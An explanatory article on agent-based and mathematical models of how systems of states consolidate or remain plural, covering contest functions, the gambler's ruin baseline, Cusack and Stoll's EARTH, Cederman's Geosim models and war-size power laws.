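# Computer and mathematical models of how state systems consolidate or stay plural

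## What does it mean to simulate a system of states?

A simulated state system is an artificial world, usually a computer program, in which states hold territory and fight over it. Researchers have built such worlds since the 1970s to study why some regions stay divided among many independent states for centuries while others end up under a single ruler. The researcher sets rules for how the states behave, runs the program and records how many states survive over time.

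A *state system* is a set of independent political actors with no authority above them. It *consolidates* when the number of actors falls or power concentrates in a few of them. The end point is *universal empire*, where one actor holds all the territory in the model. Most of the programs are *agent-based models*, in which many actors follow simple rules and their interaction produces the overall pattern.

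Much of this work tests the old balance-of-power claim that states combine against any state that threatens to dominate. If the claim is right, a system of many powers should avoid universal empire even though none of its members is trying to preserve the system.

### The parts of a model

*From Agents to Outcomes* (Pepinsky 2005), a critical review of simulation in international relations, divides any simulation into an environment, agents, rules with their parameters, and time. A model of conquest needs a slightly more detailed list: actors, territory, power, a rule for who attacks whom, a formula for who wins, a rule for gains and losses, and a rule for when to stop. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) built a compact model with all these parts to find out whether states that overestimate their own strength do better or worse than realistic ones.

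The territory is a square grid of 30 by 30 cells, a *cell* being the smallest piece of territory in a model. Some other models use hexagons, so that each cell has up to six neighbours. The actors are 50 states, each with a capital and one or more adjoining cells. A state's power is its stock of resources. Every state starts with 10 units per cell and extracts one more unit from each of its cells at every time step, so conquering land gives it more resources for later wars.

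To decide whom to attack, each state estimates its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacks the one it has the best chance against, provided that chance exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. It sees its neighbours' strength accurately but multiplies its own by a "confidence factor", so a state with a factor of 2 plans as if it had twice its actual resources. A state at war on several fronts must divide its resources among them in proportion to the size of each enemy. A state cannot foresee whether a third state will attack it or its target in the same step.

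The next step is the *contest function*, the formula that turns two sides' strengths into their chances of winning or their shares of the prize. Johnson and colleagues use an S-shaped curve. An attacker that commits half of all the resources in a fight has an even chance of winning, and a slope parameter sets how fast its chances improve as its share rises. This slope is the model's *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly an advantage in strength translates into an advantage in outcome. The curve uses the two sides' actual strengths, whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

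Another common form is easier to work by hand. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, which models how warring villages merge into chiefdoms and break up again, makes each side's chance proportional to its strength raised to an exponent:

chance that A beats B = Aᵏ / (Aᵏ + Bᵏ)

Suppose A is twice as strong as B. With an exponent of 1, the odds are 2 to 1, a 67% chance for A. With an exponent of 2, they are 4 to 1, or 80%. An exponent of 0 makes every war a coin toss, and a very large one makes the stronger side win almost every time. Of the six parameters varied in that model, the exponent was one of the two with the largest effect on the results.

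The rule for gains and losses determines what the winner takes. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the winner takes one adjacent cell, chosen at random, from the loser. A state that loses its capital breaks up, and its remaining provinces become independent. Provinces that an enemy's advance cuts off from their capital also become independent. In other models, the winner takes the whole defeated state at once.

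Finally, the model needs a rule for ending a *run*, which is one execution from start to finish. Johnson and colleagues end a run when one state is left or when 50 steps pass without fighting. Because chance affects every run, a single one may be unrepresentative, so researchers report results over many. Johnson and colleagues aggregated 200 runs.

### Why run a program instead of arguing in words

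The overconfidence question shows why simulation is useful, because a plausible verbal argument turns out to be wrong in the model. Overconfident states fight extra wars, all against stronger opponents, so they should lose them and die out. Johnson and colleagues took this as their null hypothesis, but in their runs moderately overconfident states came to predominate.

The verbal argument did not account for how the wars interact. A state that fights often has more chances of a lucky streak, and an early streak brings land, whose resources make the next victory more likely. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour in the same step, without being programmed to ally, so the victim has to split its defence.

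Pepinsky gives three reasons why researchers turn to simulation. Some problems have no known mathematical solution. Some systems have too many interacting parts to follow in prose. Finally, researchers can't rerun 1914 to see what would have happened if the assassin at Sarajevo had missed, but they can delete one rule from a simulation and run it again a few hundred times.

He is nonetheless sceptical of the results. He argues that data from a simulation reflect the theory built into it, so they cannot test whether that theory fits the real world. In the models he reviewed, states are usually the only actors, they sit on a flat plane with edges, and they fight only their neighbours. He complains in particular that researchers assumed, without checking, that the shape of the map made no difference.

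Johnson and colleagues did test their own result by varying the model. Overconfidence still won when they changed the size of the grid or removed its edges. But when they lowered the attack threshold below 0.5, so that states would attack even against the odds, *under*confident states did best. Simulations can therefore show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, which is hard to learn from an essay. This doesn't answer Pepinsky's deeper objection, since a result can survive every change to a model and still be false of the world.

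The earliest simulations of international politics used human decision-makers. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced those in the Inter-Nation Simulation, a "man-machine" exercise, with code. In 1977 Bremer and Mihalka published a model of conquest on a map of hexagons. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* traces the later work through Cusack and Stoll (1990), Cederman (1997) and Cioffi-Revilla (2005), and criticizes most of this research for using few runs and looking only at the size of states. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, moved to real geography, with agrarian states and steppe confederations competing across Afro-Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The literature is still small. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field that applies mathematical models to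 history, found thirteen works whose main contribution is a formal model, and only some of those concern competing states.

### Measuring consolidation

The obvious measure of consolidation is the number of surviving states. A second is *endurance*, how long a simulated system keeps more than one independent state. Each run either reaches universal empire or doesn't, so researchers can also report the share of runs that do.

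Counting states is crude, though. One giant surrounded by nine single-cell survivors makes ten states, and so do ten equals. Political scientists met the same difficulty with parliaments, where a dozen parties may hold seats and two of them matter. Their remedy, which Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, credits to Laakso and Taagepera (1979), is to divide one by the sum of the squared shares. Applied to states, it gives an *effective number of powers*:

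effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here each s is one state's share of the total territory, or of whatever else the researcher treats as power. Squaring gives large shares more weight. If three states hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the map, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. According to a reference page from Trinity College Dublin, a score of 4.14 means that a party system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size. The formula also applies to things other than parties. In *Effective Size and Number of Components*, Taagepera and Grofman connect it to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration, and apply their general formula to the concentration of population and national product.

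The effective number can be nearly the same for very different systems. If one state holds 70% of the territory and thirty states hold 1% each, the effective number is about 2.03, almost the same as for two equal rivals, even though the first system is close to universal empire and the second is a standoff. It is safer to read the effective number alongside the largest state's share.

### Two states and a coin

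A useful baseline for studying consolidation is a simulation in which only chance drives it. Two states divide a map of N territories, with one holding a of them and the other holding the remaining N − a. Each round, a fair coin decides which state takes one territory from the other. Size doesn't affect the odds, and neither state has any plan or advantage.

One state still ends up with the whole map. From any position, a long enough streak of heads ends the contest, and with no limit on the number of rounds, such a streak is certain to happen. Each state's chance of being the last one left equals its starting share of the map.

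Probability theorists call this problem the gambler's ruin, and they can also calculate how long it takes. Write E(a) for the average number of rounds left when the first state holds a territories. One round passes, and then the state has one territory more or one fewer, with equal chance:

E(a) = 1 + ½E(a + 1) + ½E(a − 1)

At either end no rounds remain, so E(0) and E(N) are both zero. The solution, which Meyer (2012), in *gamblers time to win*, a set of lecture slides, calls an elegant result, is

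E(a) = a(N − a)

The contest lasts 2,500 rounds on average when it starts with 100 territories split evenly, and 10,000 when it starts with 200 split the same way, so the length of a contest means little without the size of the map.

Averages can mislead here as well. Meyer's example is a gambler who starts with $1 and aims for $1,000. The formula gives an average of 999 bets, but half of these gamblers go broke on the first bet, and a few very long games pull the average up. A state with one territory against 999 is in the same position.

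Suppose each state's chance of winning a round equals its current share of the territory, rather than staying at 50 percent. This is the contest function above with an exponent of 1. From the same 50-50 start on 100 territories, the average duration falls from 2,500 rounds to about 147, because even a small lead makes a state more likely to win the next round. The coin-toss figure is a useful benchmark. If a simulated system lasts much longer than pure chance would allow, something in its rules is holding it together, and if it collapses much sooner, something is driving the collapse.

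With three or more states, the calculations quickly become impractical, even without geography or a choice of whom to attack. Most researchers then switch to simulation.

### When does a run count as stable?

In the coin-toss world universal empire is permanent. Once one state holds everything there is no opponent left to win a territory back. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, a textbook chapter, gives the technical term for such end points, *absorbing states*: positions that a process can enter and never leave. ("State" here means a condition of the process and has nothing to do with governments.)

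Any model with an absorbing end that chance can always reach will get there eventually, so the result depends on when the run stops. If the fair-coin contest starts from 50-50 on 100 territories and stops after 500 rounds, about 95 runs in 100 still have two states, and the system looks stable. If the same runs continue to 10,000 rounds, about 1 in 100 still has two. In such a model, "stable" often means only that the run stopped before the system collapsed.

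Some theorists define stability more strictly. Van Belle (1998) reports in *Balance of Power and System Stability* that game-theoretic work on the balance of power defines it as the continued survival of *all* participants. By that standard, a system that shrinks from ten states to nine has already failed, but under the looser definition it would still be stable with only two. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same run was stable without either being wrong.

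*Secession*, in which part of a state breaks away to become independent again, can make universal empire temporary. Suppose we add a rule to the coin-toss world that whenever a single state holds the whole map, there is a 1 in 100 chance each round that one territory revolts and becomes a rival. Over a very long run, the system spends about half its time united and half divided, and never settles into either condition. Since every long enough run will include both, the sensible question is what share of the time one state holds the whole map.

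Published models differ in whether a single remaining state can break up. Johnson and colleagues allow no secession of part of a state. Provinces in their model can break free only through war, so the last state cannot break up because it has nobody left to fight. Most of their runs ended with one state. In *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, villages can rebel against their chief, and some become independent when he dies. Each run lasts 1,000 simulated years, whatever happens in it. A single polity occasionally absorbed every village, but it held them all for at most 35% of the run.

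## Does a world of self-interested states keep its balance?

In Bremer and Mihalka's 1977 model, states on a map of hexagons pursue their own interests, fight and take land from one another. If many of them survive anyway, the balance of power has maintained itself. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll later built a more elaborate version called EARTH.

In *Exploring Realpolitik*, Cusack and Stoll (1990) studied the doctrine that states pursue power and security and treat moral aims as secondary. One reason they gave for writing a program was that the doctrine's key terms are vague. A program can't run until someone has decided what counts as power and what a state does when a neighbour is attacked. They called their basic version the Automatic Stabilization Model.

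Pepinsky explains what "automatic" means here with the example of an engineer who simulates air flowing past a wing. She programs the air particles and the wing, and at a high enough speed the wing lifts, although she never programmed lift. He calls such a result an emergent property. A balance among states that care only about their own gains would be emergent too. If the programmer tells states to oppose the strongest, their balancing is not a finding, but the simulation can still show whether it helps them survive.

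### How EARTH works

EARTH starts with 98 states, each a single hexagon, in 7 rows of 14. The program gives each one a random amount of power and a random growth rate, so any balance has to be remade as some states outgrow others. If two equally powerful neighbours grew by 3% and 1% per step, the first would be twice as powerful as the second after about 35 steps.

At each step the program picks a state that may start a dispute. A state's chance of being picked is usually proportional to its power. The chosen state looks for a target, but it judges the power of others with some error. Other states can then join either side in up to three rounds of alliance-building. Each new ally changes the odds, so a state that stayed out when the defence looked hopeless may join in a later round if the defence looks stronger. If war follows, fighting uses up power, and the loser also pays reparations and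 gives up territory.

The rule for choosing which state can start a dispute favours large states, even if they are no better than others at winning wars. When 98 states are equal in power, each gets about 1% of the opportunities to start a dispute, but a state that has grown to hold half of all power gets about half of them.

A run ends when it reaches universal empire, which is permanent in this model, or a step limit, which Cusack and Stoll set at 1,000 in a 1994 study. Universal empire takes 97 eliminations, so a system that lost one state every ten steps would barely reach it in time. A system that lost one every twenty steps would still have about half its states at the limit.

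### Four policies and one dispute

Cusack and Stoll distinguish four types of state. In their simplest form, the policies work like this:

- A *primitive power seeker* attacks when it thinks it is stronger, and joins the side it expects to win.
- A *power balancer* joins the weaker side, to stop the stronger one from growing.
- A *rational* state estimates what it would gain or lose from each option and picks the best.
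- A *collective security* state never attacks, and always helps the victim of an attack.

This example uses invented numbers and simpler rules than EARTH's, so it can be worked through by hand. Four states can all reach one another. A has 45 units of power, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 10. A threatens D. The odds come from the contest function in the previous section with an exponent of 2, so a side with twice the power has an 80% chance of winning.

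Alone, D has almost no hope, since A would win 95% of the time. What happens next depends on B and C.

| Policy of B and C | What they do | Power for A's side and D's side | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive power seeker | Join A | 90 and 10 | 99% |
| Power balancer | Join D | 45 and 55 | 40% |
| Collective security | Join D | 45 and 55 | 40% |
| Rational, war cheap | Join A | 90 and 10 | 99% |
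| Rational, war moderately expensive | Stay out | 45 and 10 | 95% |

With both balancers and collective security states, A faces a stronger coalition and should back down. But a narrow balance gives little protection when states judge power badly. If A underestimates the coalition's power by 20%, it will count 44 units instead of 55, conclude that it is just ahead with its own 45, and attack.

Balancers and collective security states behave identically here because the aggressor is also the strongest state. If B attacks A instead, balancers still oppose the strongest state, so C and D join B, giving its side 55 units against A's 45. Collective security states defend A, leaving B with 25 units against 75. They oppose whichever state attacked, so they protect even the strongest state as long as it isn't the aggressor.

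### When does a war pay?

The rational states in the table need a way to calculate. Suppose that the losing side hands over a fraction r of its power, which the winners divide in proportion to their own strength. Every state that fights also loses a fraction c of its power, whether it wins or not. Call the total power of a state's own side S and that of the enemy T, and let p be the chance that its own side wins. For each unit of power the state brings to the war, its expected gain is

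r × [p × T/S − (1 − p)] − c

The first term in the brackets is its share of the spoils, and the second is its loss if the war goes badly. With an exponent of 1, the two terms cancel. The stronger side wins more often, but it has more to lose and less to take from its opponent, so its expected gain is zero before costs and any cost makes the war a losing bet. With an exponent above 1, the stronger side can expect a gain before costs. How much war a population of rational states produces therefore depends heavily on decisiveness.

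In the dispute over D, with an exponent of 2 and reparations of 20%, A gains from attacking alone if fighting uses up less than about 3.3% of its power. B gains from joining A only if fighting uses up less than about 2.4%. When fighting uses up 1%, all three larger states attack D. At 3%, only A attacks, and at 4%, no state does.

Doubling the reparations to 40% doubles these limits, so the outcome depends on the cost of war relative to the spoils. High war costs protect D more reliably than its neighbours' goodwill does, but they also discourage rescue, because a third state that counts only its own gains will not give up much to save D.

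This calculation covers only the next war. Suppose B and C join A, and the three absorb D, the smallest state, and divide its 10 units in proportion to their strength. Ignoring losses in the war, A ends up with 50 of the 100 units. B and C together still only match A, as they did before the war, and D is no longer there to make their side stronger than A's. If B and C stay out and A takes all of D, A has 55 units to their 45, the reverse of the balance they could have had by defending D.

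Whether self-interest preserves a balance depends partly on how far ahead states look. A state that considers only what it can gain from the present dispute may help build the empire that later absorbs it.

### The case against collective security

Realists, who hold that states without a common authority must rely on their own power, object that collective security commits a state to fight over places where it has nothing at stake. Each member would rather others did the fighting, so the promised coalition may not form. A state that keeps its promises weakens itself in repeated wars, while its neighbours stay out and grow stronger.

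In the example, with reparations of 20% and a war cost of 1%, B gains about 0.2 units on average if it defends D together with C, but loses about 0.9 if C does not join in. B therefore has reason to defend D only if it trusts C to do the same. B would gain more, about 0.35, by joining A while C stays out.

Idealists answer that aggression would be rare if enough states could be relied on to resist it. Cusack (2011), in *The management of power in a warring state system*, tested the two positions with a large-scale simulation that compared balancing, collective security and a laissez-faire policy. (2011 is the date of the online edition; the discussion paper's series number places it in 1988.) He judged each policy by whether the system of many states survived and whether individual states did. The results tended to favour the idealist position on both measures.

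The second standard gives the more surprising result, because the realist objection roughly implies that collective security is good for the system but bad for the states that practise it. A system can also survive at the expense of its members, as the European system of great powers did when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

This result bears on only one half of the realists' objection. If a program assigns a state the policy of collective security and the state always follows it, the promised help always arrives. Such a simulation can test whether loyal states get exploited, but not whether states would be loyal in the first place, which is the main worry of the more worldly realists.

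Collective security might prevent many early conquests even if only a minority of states practise it. Early in a run, when states are roughly equal, a state attacked by one of its six neighbours has five potential helpers. If one state in five practises collective security, the chance that at least one of those five does is 67%. If two in five practise it, the chance is 92%. With an exponent of 2, a single helper cuts an equal attacker's chance of victory from 50% to 20%, as long as the other neighbours stay out.

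This stops working once a state like A holds 45% of all power, because D then needs help from both B and C to have the stronger side. A few loyal states can do the most good before any large power exists, when there may seem to be little reason to make commitments.

Such comparisons also rest on too few runs, a problem that *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* criticizes in most of the early work. If 12 runs out of 20 end in universal empire, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With only 20 runs of each, two policies could be told apart only if their results differed enormously. With 200 runs, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

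### One war at a time

The early models process disputes one at a time. One state starts a quarrel, the others decide whether to join, and the war ends before the next quarrel begins. This simplifies the programming, but it means that no potential ally is already fighting elsewhere when a victim needs help. In 1992 Duffy built a version that allowed several wars at once, and his results cast doubt on some of the earlier findings.

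The order of events could matter. In the earlier example, A threatens D, and B and C are ready to defend it. The coalition has 55 units, and A has a 40% chance of winning. If a fifth state threatens C at the same moment, C keeps its forces at home, the coalition shrinks to 35 units, and A's chance rises to 62%. No state has changed its policy, and C would have helped D if the two threats had come at different times.

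Simultaneous wars can also hurt the aggressor. If A has to keep 15 of its 45 units at home to guard another border, it attacks the full coalition with 30, and its chance of winning falls to 23%. Letting wars overlap could speed up consolidation or slow it down, depending on whether defenders or attackers have to divert more of their forces, and that is hard to guess without running the program.

Pepinsky raises the same difficulty about international simulations in general, asking whether their findings would hold under a different specification. One of his examples is the rule for starting a war. States might always attack once the ratio of power passes a threshold, or they might become more likely to attack as the ratio rises, and the two rules could produce different patterns. Under the threshold rule, a small lead either always triggers an attack or has no effect. Under the gradual rule,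 a slightly weaker state will sometimes attack anyway, and a much stronger one will sometimes leave its neighbour alone. Verbal theories of the balance of power are seldom precise enough to distinguish between the two rules.

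## What happens when states grow out of smaller units?

Theories of the balance of power usually start from a list of states. In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman objected that the list itself needs explaining, because states form, merge and dissolve. Researchers who take Britain, France and Prussia as given can study whether those states will balance against one another, but not why Prussia survived and Burgundy didn't.

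Cederman calls the mistake reification, which means treating a changing social arrangement as fixed. Cederman (2002) concedes in *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling* that the assumption makes sense while borders are stable. It fails at times like the end of the Cold War, when several states broke up within a few years, and it almost always fails over centuries. In *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, Cederman (2001) cites Charles Tilly's estimate that Europe had about 500 independent political units at the start of the early modern period. About twenty remained by the later twentieth century.

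Cederman built on a model by Bremer and Mihalka in which borders could already move. The main difference is that a state in Cederman's model consists of a capital and the provinces it has conquered, and a war can move a single province from one state to another, whereas a war in the earlier model decides the fate of a whole country at once.

### Predators on a lattice

The model in the 1997 book starts with 400 small states, one in each cell of a 20 by 20 square lattice. David Lazer, a political scientist, described the main rules in a 2001 review of the book. The researcher chooses what proportion of the states are *predators*. The others are *status quo* states, which don't start wars. In each period, every state receives a random quantity of resources for attack and defence.

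A predator attacks a neighbour if its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a set ratio. Whether it conquers the neighbour depends on the ratio of the two sides' forces at their shared border. A large predator can therefore attack a weaker neighbour and fail to conquer it, because it has other borders to guard.

The 2001 version, which Cederman describes as a slight elaboration of the earlier framework, has a rule for dividing forces among fronts. A state spreads a small share of its resources evenly over its borders and sends the rest where its neighbours are strong or active. If attacked, it fights back until one side wins or the battle ends in a draw. It leaves peaceful neighbours alone unless it is much stronger, and an unprovoked attack becomes likely when its local forces reach about 2.2 times the neighbour's.

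To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each state divides half its forces equally among its fronts and the other half in proportion to each neighbour's power. A state with 60 units has three neighbours, with 10, 20 and 30 units. It puts 10 units on each front from the first half and adds 5, 10 and 15 from the second, so 15 units face the weakest neighbour. If that neighbour's only other border is with a state of 20 units, it can put 6.25 of its 10 units against the big state. The big state's advantage is six to one overall but only 2.4 to one at this border, which is barely enough for an attack.

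After a conquest, the defeated unit becomes a province of the victor. If the unit was a province of another state, that state loses only that province, but a state that loses its capital breaks up. The capital taxes its provinces, and the revenue pays for later wars. It collects almost everything from nearby provinces but only about 20% from remote ones.

Provinces in the 2001 version never rebel, so nothing can break up a universal empire. Cederman and Girardin (2005) note in *Growing Sovereignty* that some other models in the family include secession.

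### One power, six powers or sixty-six

Kenneth Waltz's structural realism predicts that competition among states tends to produce a balance of power. Cederman found that realist predictions hold in some of his artificial worlds but depend on fierce competition for power, which can leave one dominant state instead of a balance. Lazer calls this process hegemonic take-off. Once a predator empire passes a critical size, it faces no serious competition if its potential rivals haven't had time to grow. Contrary to realist expectations, Cederman found that defensive alliances and an advantage for the defence made take-off more likely. Lazer's review shows that one power can take over, but doesn't give the number of runs in which this happened.

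In one run of the 2001 version, 900 single-cell states began on a 30 by 30 grid, and 66 larger states remained after 500 periods. Cederman then introduced a new military technique that lowered the force ratio needed for attack and victory by 10%, from 2.2 to about 2. Each state had a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting it in any period, whatever its neighbours did, so about half would have it within 700 periods. By period 10,000, six states were left, all with the new technique.

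The new technique made states bolder and more effective in battle, but a state that had it could still fall if its neighbours attacked at the right moment. In the first wave of conquest, one of the two states that disappeared had already adopted the technique, and some larger states that lacked it joined the war and gained land.

Cederman says the first phase needed precise tuning to produce a system of many states, partly because the model has no secession. He also wanted that phase to be fairly stable, so that he could attribute the later wars to the new technique. The 66 states are therefore not evidence that many powers naturally survive. Without secession, most of Johnson and colleagues' runs ended with a single state, so researchers using models of this kind have to take deliberate steps to preserve many states.

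Lazer admired the 1997 result but questioned how widely it applied. The realists whom Cederman criticized were writing about a handful of great powers, as in the nineteenth century, whereas his simulation starts with hundreds of tiny states. Lazer suggested checking whether the finding held in the runs where a few great powers emerged. He also thought that natural and cultural barriers might stop an empire before it absorbed everyone, as he believed they had limited the growth of the German and Italian states. Cederman had tried a variant in which large states extract less per unit of size, but its map did not include mountains or different peoples.

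A less obvious difficulty, which Lazer points out, is that large states have steadier incomes than small ones. Each cell produces a random quantity of resources, independently of the others, and a state's income is the sum. Suppose every cell produces either 5 or 15 units with equal probability. If two neighbouring states have one cell each, one will be three times as strong as the other in half of all periods. If they have 25 cells each, one will be twice as strong as the other in only about three periods in a million.

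This seemingly minor income rule makes the early world turbulent and a later standoff between two large states almost permanent. Real incomes may not work this way, because a bad harvest or a financial crisis often hits a whole country at once, and then size gives much less protection.

Lazer illustrates the general problem with a story about Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life research. Langton once tried to have students at a summer school act out the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. With 100 people in a 10 by 10 square, someone always made a mistake, which destroyed the patterns, and Langton gave up after almost an hour. Lazer thought Cederman had tested more alternative specifications than was usual in the field, and he wanted such tests to become far more extensive as computers got faster.

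### Power that fades with distance

Cederman's later models belong to a family called Geosim, in which distance plays a large part. A capital extracts the most from nearby provinces and can use the most force there, and both decline with distance. The curve describing this decline is called a *loss-of-strength gradient*, an idea that goes back to Kenneth Boulding's 1963 work.

*Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman 2003) uses such a model to study why most wars are small and a few are enormous. *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* (2010), a blog's reprint of a late draft of that article, describes a 50 by 50 grid with about 200 states, most of which already have several provinces. States need a local advantage of about three to one before they attack, and the tax rate on remote provinces is about 10%.

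Technological change lets every capital tax and fight further from home. An invented example shows why this leads to conquest. A compact state has ten provinces, all close to the capital, and each yields one unit. Its sprawling neighbour has forty, but thirty of them are remote and yield only a tenth of a unit each. The neighbour therefore has four times the land but only 30% more resources, 13 units to the compact state's 10. If better roads or railways bring all forty provinces within reach, the neighbour will have 40 units while the compact state still has 10, and the compact state will be in danger even though neither has conquered anything.

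In the sample run, the states competed for 500 periods with fixed technology. A few collapsed, but the number of states rose from 200 to 205. Over the next 10,000 periods, the reach of every capital grew steadily, and 35 states survived. Some of the survivors were small, and these usually had fewer fronts to defend. The edge of the map partly protected a few of them, so Pepinsky's criticism of flat worlds with edges applies here.

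### Do the simulated wars look like real ones?

This is one of the few models of state systems that have been compared with data. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, sorted the deadly quarrels of 1820 to 1945 by size. He counted 188 with about a thousand deaths, 63 with about ten thousand, 24 with about a hundred thousand, five with about a million, and the two world wars. With each tenfold increase in deaths, quarrels were roughly a third as common.

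Such a pattern is a *power law*. If S is the size of a war and s any chosen size, then

P(S > s) = C × sᴰ

where C is a constant and D a negative number. On a graph with logarithmic scales the points fall on a straight line whose slope is D. A slope of −0.41 means that raising the threshold s tenfold makes a war above it 2.6 times rarer.

Cederman borrows his explanation from the physics of sandpiles. As grains fall steadily on a pile, tension builds and occasionally sets off an avalanche, usually small but sometimes huge. Physicists call this *self-organized criticality*. In the model, technological change takes the place of the falling sand. It gradually makes borders untenable, and one conquest can upset the balance on the next border.

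A second rule lets wars spread. A state at peace considers an unprovoked attack in only one period in a hundred, but if a neighbour is fighting, it does so every period. Cederman calls this contextual activation. The model has no alliances, so wars can spread only from neighbour to neighbour.

The program groups neighbouring states that are fighting one another into a cluster and counts the cluster's fighting as one war, including any lull of up to twenty periods. It measures the size of the war by the total damage to all sides.

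Cederman ran the model fifteen times and got a median slope of −0.55. The sample run had a slope of −0.64. He found slopes of −0.41 for the real wars of 1820 to 1997 and −0.57 for great-power wars between 1495 and 1965. *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence* (Cederman 2008), a set of slides for a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the number of wars behind two of these slopes, 97 for the real wars of 1820 to 1997 and 218 for the sample run. It also splits the great-power wars at the French Revolution. The last two columns of this table follow from the slopes.

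| Wars | Slope | How much rarer if the threshold is 10 times higher | How much rarer if it is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1820–1997 | −0.41 | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| Great-power wars, 1495–1965 | −0.57 | 3.7 times | 51 times |
| Great-power wars before 1789 | −0.69 | 4.9 times | 117 times |
| Great-power wars after 1789 | −0.39 | 2.5 times | 15 times |
| Simulation, median of 15 runs | −0.55 | 3.5 times | 45 times |
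| Simulation, sample run | −0.64 | 4.4 times | 83 times |

The typical run closely matches the long record of great-power wars, but it produces too few very large wars to match the record since 1820. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the slope depends on how the program separates one war from the next. When Cederman allowed lulls of ten periods instead of twenty, the median slope became −0.60; when he allowed forty, it became −0.50. Both changes are larger than the gap between the simulation and the great-power data.

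The split at 1789 is another difficulty, because the figure of −0.57 averages over two periods with very different slopes, and the typical run resembles neither. Cederman hypothesizes that nationalism made later wars larger. In his account, nationalist governments could extract more from their populations and were more willing to take risks, and because they mobilized at different speeds, the balance of power shifted abruptly. The 2003 model does not include nationalism, and its technology improves at a constant rate.

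The experiments in which he removed a rule are more informative. Without technological change, the simulated wars covered only 1.4 orders of magnitude, compared with more than four in the sample run, and the straight line fitted less well. Removing contextual activation made the fit even worse, so both mechanisms matter in this model. Enlarging the grid, dividing forces differently and changing the distance curve had little effect.

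Cederman measures the fit by R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. The median run scored 0.991, and the real wars since 1820 scored 0.985. But a cumulative count can only fall as size increases, so high scores are easy to get. Even the runs without technological change, which he considers a failure, scored 0.941. What generates large wars was still an open question more than twenty years later, when *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) argued that a better understanding of how conflicts grow would help explain the mechanisms.

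This comparison supports the model's results on consolidation only indirectly, because Cederman compared the sizes of wars with data, not the number of surviving states. He admits that calibration was difficult because he needed a system that "simmers" without "boiling over" into constant war. When he lowered the attack threshold from 3 to 2.5, he also had to halve the amount of technological change to prevent one conflict from spreading across the whole map. The fall from 205 states to 35 therefore comes from settings he chose to keep the system between stagnation and general war.

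### Provinces that break away

Cederman lists secession and civil war among the 2003 model's omissions, since they could slow an empire's growth by breaking it up from within. He had already written a separate model of national movements in a multinational empire for the 1997 book. That model represents each culture as two binary digits, such as 00 or 01, and the dominant centre as 1?, where the question mark matches either digit.

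Movements against the centre can be narrow or broad. A movement of type 01 includes only people with culture 01, while a movement of type 0? includes people with culture 00 or 01. A movement's success depends on how inclusive it is. Lazer thought this captured something essential about how national movements compete, though he found no particularly novel propositions in the results.

A later version, Geosim 5, combines several of these elements in one simulation. It adds terrain and a cultural landscape, which partly addresses Lazer's complaint about featureless geography. States form until period 2,000, and from then until period 5,000 the model includes national identities and demands for self-determination.

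Cederman's 2008 slides compare the sizes of simulated states with those of real ones. Both follow a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. But the simulated states are much more alike in size than the real ones. The spread of the fitted curve is 1.02 for real states in 1815 and 0.79 in 1998, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for the simulated states at those dates. This is a serious discrepancy for studying the concentration of power, because inequality among states is a large part of what the model would have to get right.

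### When the kind of state changes

In all these models, a capital rules its provinces directly, which medieval kings mostly could not do. They depended on lords who collected taxes and raised troops in their own lands and kept a good part of both. Tilly calls this *indirect rule* and argues that every large European state relied on it before the seventeenth century. Under *direct rule*, officials answerable to the centre collect the taxes and raise the troops.

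Cederman and Girardin asked whether better technology alone could explain the shift from indirect to direct rule. They begin with a row of five provinces, the fourth of which is the capital. Each province produces one unit. A superior takes half of a subordinate's income, less 20% for every step of distance.

Suppose provinces 1 and 3 pay the lord of province 2, who in turn pays the capital. The lord receives 0.4 units from each and has one unit of his own, for a total of 1.8. The capital is two steps away and gets 32% of that, or 0.576. It also receives 0.4 from province 5 and 0.5 from its own land. These figures add up to 1.476, although Cederman and Girardin print 1.576. If the capital taxed all four provinces directly, it would have 1.876.

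Cederman and Girardin prove that if power declines by a constant percentage with each step, direct rule always brings in more than indirect rule for a state that extends more than one step from its capital. Indirect rule reduces the losses from distance, but never by enough to make up for the intermediary's cut. Feudalism would therefore make no sense under this assumption.

The result changes if a ruler can tax fully up to a certain distance and not at all beyond it. If the tax rate is again one half and the limit is one step, a capital that rules directly collects 0.5 units on each side, however long the row of provinces. A chain of lords, each taxing the next, collects 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, approaching 1. With a limit of three steps, the advantage reverses, because direct rule collects 1.5 per side and the chain still collects less than 1.

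Cederman and Girardin built *OrgForms* to see whether competing states would make this change. The model is related to Geosim and allows states to have any number of layers. It starts with 200 states on a 30 by 30 grid. A state absorbs a weaker neighbour with its internal hierarchy intact and attaches it wherever this yields the most revenue. Conquest always succeeds and uses no resources. A capital can also bypass one of its lords and take over his provinces if it is strong enough and the flatter state would be more efficient.

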